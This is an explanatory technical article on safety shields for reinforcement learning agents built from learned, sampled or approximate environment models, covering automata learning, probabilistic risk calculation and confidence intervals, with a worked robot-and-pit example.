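# Shields built from learned, sampled or approximate environment models

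## What a shield is and what its guarantee assumes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. Some errors are unacceptable even once, for instance when the agent steers a drone near buildings or a robot near people. A shield restricts or overrides the agent's actions so that a stated safety requirement holds, both during and after training. Engineers compute the shield from an environment model, which describes how the environment responds to each action, and they can prove that the shield works in that model. Often nobody has a correct model, so the designer has to learn one from data, sample a simulator or train a neural network as a substitute.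 The proof then applies to the real environment only to the extent that the resulting model is accurate.

### Models, safety properties and automata

The standard environment model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An MDP without its probabilities is a transition graph, which records only the possible next states for each state and action.

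Designers usually write the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every step", X "at the next step" and F "at some step from now on". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from the study of reactive systems. Its example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow, written G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). To limit wear, the inflow valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

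Both requirements are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so every violation shows after finitely many steps. A sequence of events that makes a violation final is called a bad prefix. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) recall in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that every safety property has a finite automaton that accepts exactly its bad prefixes. The automaton reads events one at a time, keeps a small memory, and enters an error state once a violation is final. For the valve rule, the memory is a count of seconds since the last switch. If the designer runs the automaton in step with the environment model, even a rule about timing or history becomes a rule against entering states marked bad. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because no finite flight proves it false.

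### A game against the worst case

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by ignoring probabilities and treating the environment as an opponent. For the tank, they assume an outflow anywhere between 0 and 1 litre per second, and an inflow between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn to reduce, because it does not affect overflow. A reduced model that keeps only what matters for the safety property is called a safety abstraction. It can be finite and small even when the full environment is infinite or only roughly understood.

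*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes the backward search that solves the game. The search starts with the set of bad states. It repeatedly adds every state in which the environment can answer any action by the agent with a move that leads into the set, until no more states qualify. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits exactly those actions that keep the system inside this region however the environment responds. The computing time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

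The game for the tank has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve stays open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and none out, so from 94 litres the tank could reach 100. A monitor that reacted only to an overflow would act several seconds too late. When the level runs low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres again.

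Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this construction guarantees the property in every environment that the abstraction covers. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

### Risk over a horizon

The worst-case view treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one. Where every action carries some tiny risk, the winning region is empty and there is nothing left to permit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore keep the probabilities and compute how dangerous each action is. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give the calculation in its current form:

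risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · r(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The horizon h is the number of future steps that the calculation covers. The term r(s′, h − 1) is the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from s′ in the remaining steps. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching a bad state within h steps if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as safely as possible. Before training starts, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes this risk for every state and action, either exactly or within sound bounds.

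The shield then compares each action's risk with an absolute or relative threshold. An absolute threshold blocks every action whose risk exceeds a fixed number. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold, which blocks actions that are too much worse than the safest one available. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example with a threshold of 0.6 on the probability of staying safe, in a state where the best action achieves 0.75. Under the absolute rule, an action needs a probability of at least 0.6, while under the relative rule it needs only 60% of 0.75, or 0.45. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action, but an absolute one may leave none. The shield must then fall back on the least risky action or a fixed manoeuvre such as braking, and the threshold no longer limits the risk.

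Jansen and colleagues tested their shield mainly on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the bad event was being caught by a ghost. Leaving out the dots and the score shrank one maze's model from about 10^50 states to about 10^12, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest, with four ghosts, it improved the agent's scores, but the agent still won no games because a ten-step lookahead was too short to keep it from being surrounded.

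Jansen and colleagues estimated the probabilities of the ghosts' moves in this model by watching the ghosts in small mazes and counting their moves, so this early probabilistic shield already relied on a learned model. They kept the horizon short partly because errors in the learned probabilities accumulate with each further step.

### Shielding before and after the choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both can work from the same table of risks or the same winning region, so the difference matters mainly for learning.

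Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. But when the shield replaces the agent's proposed action during training, it is unclear which of the two actions should get credit for the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the proposed action, or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Under either scheme the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed.

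### The condition on which the proof rests

A shield's safety proof applies to the model, so it holds for the real system only if the model includes everything the real system can do that affects safety.

Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into a definition for the game construction. A model counts as an abstraction of the environment only if it allows every sequence of observations and actions that the environment can produce. Their algorithm counts any run that leaves the model as a win for the agent, because they require the shield to work only in environments that conform to the model. They therefore prove that a violation can occur only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong. The drawback is that once the real system does something the model excludes, the game counts as won whatever happens next, so the shield permits every action.

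A worst-case model that includes transitions that never happen in reality may make the shield block some harmless actions, but the guarantee is void if the model lacks a transition that does happen. A probabilistic shield also needs the model's probabilities to be right, or at least to overstate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics in practice, and that a point estimate, a single value with no margin of error, introduces statistical errors that compromise the guarantee.

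The guarantee also depends on perception. A shield looks up the current state in its model, so something must translate sensor readings into that state. Pranger and Könighofer have the user supply this translation as a function. A shield that keeps the system out of states labelled "collision" cannot correct a vision system that misclassifies a wall as open space.

Some test environments meet the condition by design. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically from the program that runs their grid worlds, so the model and environment agree. In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of sliding in the direction a tile tilts. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% allowed few violations, whereas the unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training, even after it had learned to collect a reasonable reward. The experiment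 is good evidence that the construction works when the model is right, but it does not test how the shield would perform with an estimated slip probability.

### A robot beside a pit

The running example from here on is a simpler version of that world. A robot crosses a row of ten tiles beside a pit, and on each tile it can move fast or slow. On a fast move, it slips into the pit with an unknown probability p. On a slow move, it slips with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Moving fast earns more reward. The permitted risk is an absolute threshold of 5%, and the horizon is ten steps. The safety abstraction needs only the robot's tile and whether it has fallen.

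The worst-case game would block every action here, because even a slow move can end in the pit. Calculating the risk instead lets the shield permit some actions. Suppose p is known to be 8%. Moving slowly over all ten tiles carries a risk of about 0.1%. Moving fast on the first tile and slowly over the other nine carries a risk of 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.0009, or about 8.1%, so the shield blocks the fast move and permits the slow one. If p were 3%, the second risk would be about 3.1% and the shield would permit both. Because moving slowly adds so little risk, the decision depends on whether p is above or below roughly 5%.

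Now suppose p is 8% but the model contains 3%. The shield does the same arithmetic, finds 3.1% and lets the robot move fast. The calculation and the proof are correct, but the robot runs a risk of 8% on a tile where the model shows 3%.

Even with a perfect model, the 5% limit applies to the risk of each decision, not to the risk of the whole crossing. If p is correctly known to be 3%, the shield permits fast on every tile, because each calculation assumes that the robot will be careful from then on. A robot that moves fast all the way falls with probability 1 − 0.97^10, about 26%. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts this limitation as a design choice, arguing that shields which count risks the agent has already survived tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

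*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves with a five-state example that a shield cannot always allow every safe policy and block every unsafe one. Chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers one harmless action and one that leads to certain disaster, and the permitted overall risk is 50%. A policy may therefore take the disastrous action in one of the states but not in both, which would make disaster certain. During any single run, the shield observes only one of the two states and has no information about what the agent would have done in the other, so it must either block some safe policies or let an unsafe one through. When judging a shield by its accident count, it therefore makes sense to check which risk the threshold was supposed to limit before suspecting the model.

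### Four starting points

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that if the dynamics are completely unknown, no method can guarantee that even the first step is safe. Every approach to learned shields assumes some knowledge or data from the start, and the choice of method depends on what the designer has.

In the hardest case, the transition graph is unknown. The designer can record the system's inputs and outputs but does not know which events can follow which. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses this case by inferring an automaton from the records while the agent trains and rebuilding the shield as the automaton changes.

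In the pit example, the graph is known because a fast move ends either on the next tile or in the pit, but the probabilities are unknown. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the graph is known and call this much more realistic than assuming that the exact probabilities are known. The probabilities can then be estimated by counting outcomes. Adding margins of error to these estimates turns the MDP into an interval MDP or, more generally, a robust MDP, which uses a range of possible probabilities instead of single values.

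Engineers of physical systems often have a simulator that they can run as many times as they like but cannot analyse exactly in a reasonable time. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), exact analysis took 41 hours to produce a usable shield for a system as simple as a bouncing ball. Sampling the simulator at the same grid resolution took between 17 and 57 minutes, but it provided statistical evidence of safety rather than a proof.

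Finally, the agent may have only raw observations, such as camera images, and no list of states from which to build a graph or a table of risks. For this case, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) proposes latent shielding, which predicts danger inside a latent world model. This model is a neural network that compresses observations and predicts how the compressed version changes after each action.

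## Learning the structure of the environment from recorded traces

A designer who does not know the transition graph may still have a log of the system's runs. Each logged run is a trace, a sequence of actions and the outputs that followed them. Passive automata learning turns a set of traces into a finite-state model that reproduces them and also predicts unrecorded runs. It is called passive because the algorithm cannot request more traces.

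A shield needs those predictions. Without them it could block only exact repeats of action sequences that have already ended in an accident.

### From a tree of traces to a model

Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe the usual technique, state merging. The algorithm first arranges the traces in a prefix tree, which contains only the recorded behaviour. The root represents the start of every run, each branch represents an action and its output, and two traces share a path until they differ.

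The algorithm then looks for nodes that represent the same state of the environment, reached by different routes. Two nodes are compatible if the same actions afterwards led to the same outputs wherever both nodes have data. The algorithm merges compatible nodes by redirecting the branch that led to one so that it ends at the other, and combining their subtrees. Where both nodes have a branch with the same action and output, the successors must merge too, and so on down the tree. A conflict anywhere below cancels the whole merge. Redirected branches often lead back to earlier nodes, so the tree becomes a graph with loops, which predicts runs of any length.

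Most algorithms colour the nodes to avoid comparing every pair. Red nodes are confirmed states of the final model, and only the root is red at the start. Blue nodes are the direct successors of red ones. In each round the algorithm tries to merge a blue node into a red one, and if the blue node conflicts with every red node, it becomes red. When no blue nodes remain, the red nodes and the branches between them are the model.

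RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm from the early 1990s, accepts the first merge that produces no conflict. It therefore treats two nodes as the same state unless the traces contain evidence that they differ.

### A merge worked by hand

Suppose the robot's ten tiles beside the pit alternate between dry and icy, starting with a dry one. To leave chance aside for now, a fast move on ice always ends in the pit and every other move succeeds. The designer knows none of this, and the log records only the robot's actions and whether it fell. It contains three runs:

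- Run 1: slow, ok; fast, fall.
- Run 2: slow, ok; slow, ok; fast, ok.
- Run 3: fast, ok; slow, ok.

The root of the prefix tree has two successors, "after fast" and "after slow". RPNI visits nodes in order of length, then alphabetically, so it first compares "after fast" with the root. The only action recorded at both nodes is a slow move, which succeeded both times. Nothing further down the tree conflicts, so RPNI merges them. In the model, a fast move from the start then leads back to the start, where fast moves are harmless.

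RPNI next compares "after slow" with the root. A fast move ended in a fall at one and succeeded at the other, so "after slow" becomes a second state. The remaining nodes merge into the root without conflict. The finished model has two states and reproduces all three runs.

A shield computed from this model correctly blocks a fast move after one slow move. But it permits a fast move after another fast move, when the robot is on ice, and the robot falls. The log had no record of two fast moves in a row, and the wrong merge filled that gap with a record from the dry tile.

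RPNI could also have made the correct merge, between "after fast" and "after slow". Both describe the second tile, and they agree on the one action they share. If RPNI had merged them, the shield would have blocked the second fast move before anyone had tried it. Both merges fit the traces equally well, and RPNI chose between them based on the order in which it compared states.

Adding a fourth run (fast, ok; fast, fall) makes "after fast" conflict with the root, so it becomes the second state. "After slow" merges into that state, and the third tile merges into the root. The model now matches the real tiles, but the run that corrected it ended in the pit.

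### Learning a shield while the agent trains

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues use RPNI to infer their automaton during training. At regular intervals, their program reruns RPNI on the full log of actions and outputs and solves the worst-case game again to get a new shield.

RPNI cannot represent chance, so the method requires the environment to be deterministic once both players' moves are known. In the water tank, for example, the inflow and outflow at each step count as moves by the environment. The log has to contain these moves even though the agent cannot control them.

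Waga and colleagues made two changes to the standard procedure, one of which concerns unexplored actions. A learned automaton lacks transitions for actions that nobody has tried in a given state, and the usual game construction blocks such actions because it finds no transition that stays safe. Early in training, that would block almost every action. They therefore add an artificial state that always counts as safe and send every missing transition there. The shield then blocks an action only if the learned automaton contains an environment response that leads to a violation.

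The other change is a minimum-evidence rule for merging. With few traces, RPNI merges so readily that harmless actions often look unsafe. In the modified version, two nodes can merge only if the same sequence of actions and outputs, longer than a threshold, follows both. Apart from rounding, the threshold is

(L − m) / m, but at most 5,

where L is the maximum length of an episode (one training run) and m is the average length so far. With a maximum of 200 steps and an average of 40, the threshold is 4. When the average reaches 100, it drops to 1. Merging thus becomes bolder as the agent survives longer. Waga and colleagues leave further study of this rule to future work.

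In the robot example, a threshold of 1 would have stopped the wrong merge, because the two nodes had only one step in common. The robot would still have fallen, because without the merge the shield would have treated the second fast move as unexplored and permitted it. The same threshold would also have stopped the right merge. The rule mainly protects the agent from a shield that blocks too much.

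### Why the shield can starve its own model

Under the theorem behind dynamic shielding, the shield is safe if the learned machine abstracts the real one. Alshiekh and colleagues set the same condition for models written by hand. Whether training ever produces such a machine is an open question.

RPNI is guaranteed to find a correct machine once the traces include a characteristic set, a collection of runs rich enough to exercise the transitions and tell different states apart. Waga and colleagues point out that the shield interferes with collecting this set, because the moves it blocks may be the ones that would distinguish two states. For example, dry and icy tiles differ only in what happens on a fast move. If an early merge treats a dry tile as icy, the shield blocks fast moves there, so the run that would show the merge is wrong never happens.

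If a wrong merge makes a dangerous action look safe, an accident tends to reveal the error. But a wrong merge that makes a safe action look dangerous can persist and reduce the agent's performance, because the shield blocks the action that would reveal the error.

Waga and colleagues respond that if the agent eventually tries every permitted action and episodes are long enough to reach every state, the traces will come to include a characteristic set for the part of the system that the shield leaves open. From then on, they argue, the shield blocks every unsafe action. They do not say how many episodes this takes or how to test whether it has happened. Brorholt and colleagues, who assume a known graph and learn only the probabilities, face the same conflict and must also plan for exploration beyond the actions their shield allows.

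### Seven tasks with a dynamic shield

Waga and colleagues tested dynamic shielding on seven tasks, with 30 training runs per task and method. They compared it with unshielded learning and with safe padding, an earlier method that also learns a model during training and blocks actions that come too close to danger. Safe padding treats each observation as a separate state. The table gives the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, and the share of test episodes without such behaviour for the best controller from each run.

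| Task | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield | Safe test episodes, no shield | Safe test episodes, dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | 100% | 100% |
| Grid world with a second robot | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | 80% | 73% |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | 100% | 100% |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | 57% | 100% |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | 100% | 100% |
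| Sidewalk robot | 374 | 428 | 273 | 93% | 89% |
| Car racing | 180 | 141 | 42 | 100% | 100% |

The dynamic shield had the lowest average number of undesired episodes in every task. The reduction ranged from about 12% for the self-driving car to over 99% in the taxi task. In car racing, where the undesired event was leaving the road and spinning, the reduction was about 77%. For the sidewalk robot, the difference of 100 episodes was small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which exceeded 300 both with and without the shield.

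Safe padding helped much less in most tasks. Waga and colleagues attribute this partly to its lack of generalisation and partly to its strict rule for safe states, which often left no permitted action, so the agent explored as if it had no shield. The comparison suggests that merging helps, although the two methods also differ in their rules for blocking actions.

In the grid world, the final controllers trained with the dynamic shield completed 73% of test episodes safely, compared with 80% without a shield and 85% with safe padding, and they earned the lowest reward. Fewer accidents during training therefore do not imply a safer controller afterwards. Waga and colleagues think over-generalisation blocked useful exploration.

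In the water tank environment, the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed from a correct, hand-written model rules out all violations, while the learned shield allowed 177 episodes with violations on average. The test conditions favoured RPNI, because Waga and colleagues removed all randomness that the log could not record as a move by the environment. For example, the racing course was the same in every episode. Learning the automata lengthened a training run by as much as two and a half hours.

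### Merging when outcomes are random

If the robot slips on only some of its fast moves, the same action in the same place produces different outputs, and RPNI's notion of a conflict no longer works. Mao, Chen and colleagues developed IOALERGIA for such systems in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012). It builds the same kind of prefix tree but also stores how many traces passed along each branch. Two nodes are compatible if they have the same label, their output frequencies are close enough for every action, and their successors pass the same test. After merging, the algorithm divides the counts by their totals to get the transition probabilities of an MDP.

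"Close enough" has a definition. If an output followed an action f₁ times out of n₁ at one node and f₂ times out of n₂ at the other, the nodes pass when

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε))

A smaller ε makes the test less sensitive to differences between nodes, so more nodes are merged and the model is smaller. If either node has no data for an action, the test passes automatically.

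The test needs a lot of data to detect differences that matter for safety. Suppose again that slips are random, and that a fast move ends in the pit 3% of the time on some tiles and 8% on others, with the permitted risk still at 5%. With ε at 0.05, the test separates such tiles only after nearly 3,000 fast moves on each. If the log contains 1,000 fast moves with 30 falls on a safer tile and 200 with 16 falls on a riskier one, the observed difference is 5 percentage points. The test tolerates a difference of almost 14, so IOALERGIA merges the tiles unless their labels or later outputs differ. The merged state shows 46 falls in 1,200 moves, or 3.8%, so the shield permits fast moves on both tiles, even though the risk on the riskier one is 8%.

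Mao and colleagues show that IOALERGIA finds the true structure and probabilities as the amount of data grows without bound. Their result assumes that whoever generates the traces keeps choosing every action, and a shield that blocks some actions violates this assumption. In their tests on simulated slot machines, the algorithm needed about 23,000 runs to recover a 437-state machine exactly, and about 72,000 for one with 1,727 states.

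The result also assumes that an action and the output that follows it always determine the next state. Mao and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by giving one reel two bar symbols that look alike but affect the other reels differently. The learned models still predicted the overall chances of winning each prize well. But with bars showing on the first two reels, the true chance of completing three bars on the next spin was 30%, and the learned models gave estimates of 3% to 7%. If the rare event had been an accident instead of a jackpot, a shield would have understated the risk in that state by a factor of four to nine. A designer who checks only a model's overall accident rate could miss such an error.

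### Iterative shields on slippery maps

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses IOALERGIA to build probabilistic shields during training. At first the agent explores without restriction. After every 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new MDP from all traces collected so far and computes a new shield from it.

The traces pass through an observation function before learning, which makes the learned MDP a safety abstraction. In the grid experiments, this function replaced the agent's coordinates with the terrain type and which neighbouring tiles were pits, so places with the same description can share data. During operation, the program follows the learned MDP, moving at each step to the successor whose label matches the latest observation.

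During training, Tappler and colleagues treat an action without data as leaving the state unchanged, so the shield permits it and the agent can try it. For the final, permanent shield, they propose modelling every such action as leading to a state that violates the safety property.

Because the final rule uses a relative threshold, here 95%, the shield permits every action in a state where no action has any data. All the actions score zero, so none is worse than the best. A designer who wants caution in such states has to add a fallback, such as stopping.

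The tests used 24 slippery grid worlds (three map types in eight sizes), with 30 repetitions of 30,000 episodes each. The shield looked two steps ahead. On the "zigzag" maps, the direct path to the goal runs over slippery tiles beside pits. Shielded and unshielded agents performed almost the same on the three smallest of these maps. From the fourth size upwards, the shielded agents did better on average. They began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents took about twice as long. On the two largest maps, the unshielded agents were still not reaching the goal consistently when training ended.

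The maps with walls, which have fewer slippery tiles, gave similar results. On the largest, shielded agents in all 30 repetitions reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents never did. On the "slippery shortcuts" maps, shielding hardly changed rewards or violations at any size. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the pits there lie further from the best paths, so agents found safe routes without a shield.

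On the largest zigzag map, the number of violations still differed greatly between repetitions at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned MDPs missed safety-relevant information, but they did not investigate this. The spread matters as much as the average to a designer, who usually trains one shield rather than 30.

Shielding helped when the learned model was smaller than the map. On the three smallest wall maps, the learned model was slightly larger because the observation function hides coordinates. Tiles with the same description can therefore behave differently, and IOALERGIA has to add states to distinguish them. The experiments compare learned shields only with no shield, so they do not show how far a learned shield falls short of one computed from the true map.

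### What each method assumes and proves

The two methods differ most clearly in whether they require a deterministic environment. The method of Waga and colleagues requires the log to record every random influence on the environment, while that of Tappler and colleagues allows outcomes to be random. Only Tappler and colleagues' method suits a robot that sometimes slips, unless a sensor reports each slip as a separate event.

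Neither method starts from a model, but both use more prior knowledge than the phrase "black box" suggests. Waga and colleagues chose what the shield observes in each task, for instance whether the racing car is on the road and which way the road curves. Tappler and colleagues use an observation function that directly reports neighbouring pits, so their method mainly has to learn how the agent slips. If the chosen observations leave out something that matters, more data will not supply it.

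Later work has tried to automate that choice. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler and Muškardin (2023) group continuous observations into clusters and use the clusters as labels. The resulting models were accurate enough to compute successful policies for standard control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Producing a good policy is a weaker test of a model than producing a good shield, because the model can be wrong about dangers that the policy never encounters.

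*ProbGuard* (2025) applies a related idea to agents based on large language models, again with categories specific to each domain. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs of household agents and autonomous vehicles and uses it to predict violations. Because a Markov chain does not represent actions, ProbGuard can predict that the agent's current course is risky but cannot rank the alternatives, which a shield must do.

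Waga and colleagues have the stronger theoretical result. They prove full safety once the learned machine abstracts the real one. Tappler and colleagues state that they cannot enforce absolute safety, since the agent must experience some violations to learn what is dangerous.

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) do obtain an unconditional guarantee from state merging. They run the automaton for the safety property along every trace and merge two nodes only if that automaton is in the same state at both. The learned automaton then never accepts an unsafe sequence. But it describes tasks learned from demonstrations for a robot to carry out, and the robot can avoid doing anything unsafe. An environment model has to include unsafe outcomes, because the environment will produce them whether or not the model includes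 them. The rule also would not have prevented the wrong merge on the icy tiles, because the robot had not yet fallen at either node.

### Letting the learner choose its experiments

Active automata learning addresses the shortage of informative traces by choosing which action sequences to run. The best-known algorithm, L∗, queries the system for its responses to particular sequences and builds a candidate model from the answers. It then uses another query to check whether the candidate is correct, and a counterexample starts another round. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) notes that the number of queries needed for a deterministic machine grows at most with the square of its number of states. *L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) extends the approach to the kind of probabilistic model that IOALERGIA learns.

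In the robot example, an active learner could request two fast moves in a row and decide from that one run whether to merge the states, without waiting for the sequence to appear in the log.

Nobody can answer the question about correctness for a black box, however, so in practice the learner runs a finite number of tests and accepts the model if none contradicts it. According to *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021), such testing can guarantee correctness when the size of the true automaton is known. A designer facing an unknown environment rarely knows that size, so the tests can all miss a dangerous transition.

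In active learning, the learner's own requests can also cause accidents, as when the request for two fast moves sends the robot into the pit. If a shield blocks the request, the learner's data remains incomplete. Active learning therefore suits a simulator, or a system that can fail with little harm and start again, better than a machine in service.

Prior knowledge can considerably reduce the number of experiments. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, study systems in which most inputs lead to a recognisable error. Learning is orders of magnitude faster if the learner knows in advance which inputs are error-free in which states, and roughly ten times faster with even limited knowledge of this kind. Their goal is speed, but a designer who can list some forbidden actions beforehand could use the same information to avoid the most dangerous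 experiments.

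## Estimating transition probabilities and their margins of error

A designer who knows the states and the possible transitions only has to learn the transition probabilities. In the pit example, the estimate of p, the probability of slipping on a fast move, has to be precise enough to tell whether p is above or below roughly 5%.

The simplest estimate of a transition probability is the observed frequency. If the log contains N tries of an action in some state, and k of them led to a particular next state, the point estimate is k/N. This estimate doesn't show how much data it is based on, because 1 slip in 30 tries and 100 slips in 3,000 tries both give 3.3%. If p is really 8%, about 30% of logs with 30 tries will contain at most one slip, and a shield built from any of those logs permits the fast move. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields built from point estimates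 often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate, even though the agents earned high rewards.

### An interval for one transition

A confidence interval adds a margin of error to the estimate. The designer chooses δ_T, the permitted probability that the interval misses the true value, and then applies a formula to N and k.

One common formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality of 1963. As stated in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022), the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−2Nε²). If each slip counts as 1 and each success as 0, the average is the observed frequency. Errors can go in either direction, which doubles the bound. Setting 2e^(−2Nε²) equal to δ_T and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval:

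ε = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

The interval runs from k/N − ε to k/N + ε, restricted to values between 0 and 1. Halving the margin ε takes four times as many tries.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each possible number of slips in N tries. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer slips would have a probability of δ_T/2. Its lower limit is the value at which k or more slips would have that probability. In formulas:

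lower limit = Beta⁻¹(δ_T/2; k, N − k + 1)

upper limit = Beta⁻¹(1 − δ_T/2; k + 1, N − k)

Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. Statistics software provides it as a standard function. The lower limit is 0 if k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k = N.

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus a few standard errors, is not a safe substitute. If the log contains no slips, the interval shrinks to the single point zero. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) lists it among the methods that can miss the true value more often than δ_T allows.

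### From one interval to the whole model

A shield's calculation uses many transitions, and one wrong interval can invalidate it. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is no larger than the sum of the individual error probabilities, whether or not the errors are related. A designer who permits a total error probability of δ over m uncertain transitions can therefore allow each one an error probability of δ_T = δ/m.

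The result is an interval MDP, which represents every MDP whose probabilities lie within the intervals and sum to one for each action. The true MDP is among them with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build such a model from a fixed log with Hoeffding intervals and compute a shield for its worst case. The next section explains this calculation.

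Suppose the row of tiles belongs to a larger site whose model has 100 uncertain transitions, and the designer wants 95% confidence overall. Each transition then gets δ_T = 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The log contains 1,000 fast moves, 10 of which slipped, and the slip probability of a slow move is still known to be 1 in 10,000.

Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of √(ln(4,000)/2,000), or 6.4 percentage points, so p could be as high as 7.4%. In the worst case, one fast move followed by nine slow ones carries a risk of 7.5%, and the shield blocks the fast move. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.25% to 2.6%, which lowers the worst-case risk to 2.7%, and the shield permits the fast move. Both calculations use the same log and confidence level, so the shield's decisions differ only because of the formula.

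Hoeffding's margin is wider because it depends only on N and must hold for every possible p. Observed frequencies vary most when p is 50%. At 1%, their variance is only about a twenty-fifth as large, which allows Clopper-Pearson to give a narrower interval. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding for its simplicity and acknowledge that other methods may give tighter intervals. When accidents are rare, Hoeffding's wider margin means that many more tries are needed. A half-width of one percentage point requires ln(4,000)/(2 × 0.01²), or 41,471 tries of a single action in a single state. Even getting the fast move permitted would take about 2,700 tries if the observed frequency stayed at 1%.

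Dividing the error among more transitions widens the interval only slowly, because δ_T appears inside a logarithm. The half-width is 4.3 points with a single uncertain transition, 6.4 with 100 and 8.0 with 10,000. Even with a single uncertain transition, the upper limit is above 5%.

The designer has to divide the permitted error by the number of transitions. The formula in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) divides the half-width instead. A designer who copied it would get an upper limit of 1.04% in this example, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

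### Narrower intervals from the same log

If an action has only two outcomes, one interval is enough for both, because their probabilities sum to one. If this is true of every action in the example, 50 intervals suffice and Hoeffding's upper limit falls slightly, to 7.2%. Meggendorfer and colleagues also allocate none of the permitted error to transitions whose exact probabilities cannot affect the result, such as those after the robot has fallen. Together with better interval formulas, these changes reduced the number of samples in their benchmarks by up to two orders of magnitude.

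Pooling can bring a larger gain. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, add up the counts of transitions known to have the same probability. The 1,000 fast moves in the example may well come from ten tiles, with 100 tries and one slip on each. Separate Clopper-Pearson intervals would then have an upper limit of about 10% per tile, and the shield would block every fast move. Pooling lowers the limit to 2.6%. But if one tile is icier than the others, pooling hides the difference, as a wrong merge does in automata learning.

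Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which relies on a normal approximation. It gives an upper limit of 2.9% in the example. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend both this interval and Clopper-Pearson, and find Clopper-Pearson narrower for probabilities close to 0 or 1, where most accident probabilities lie.

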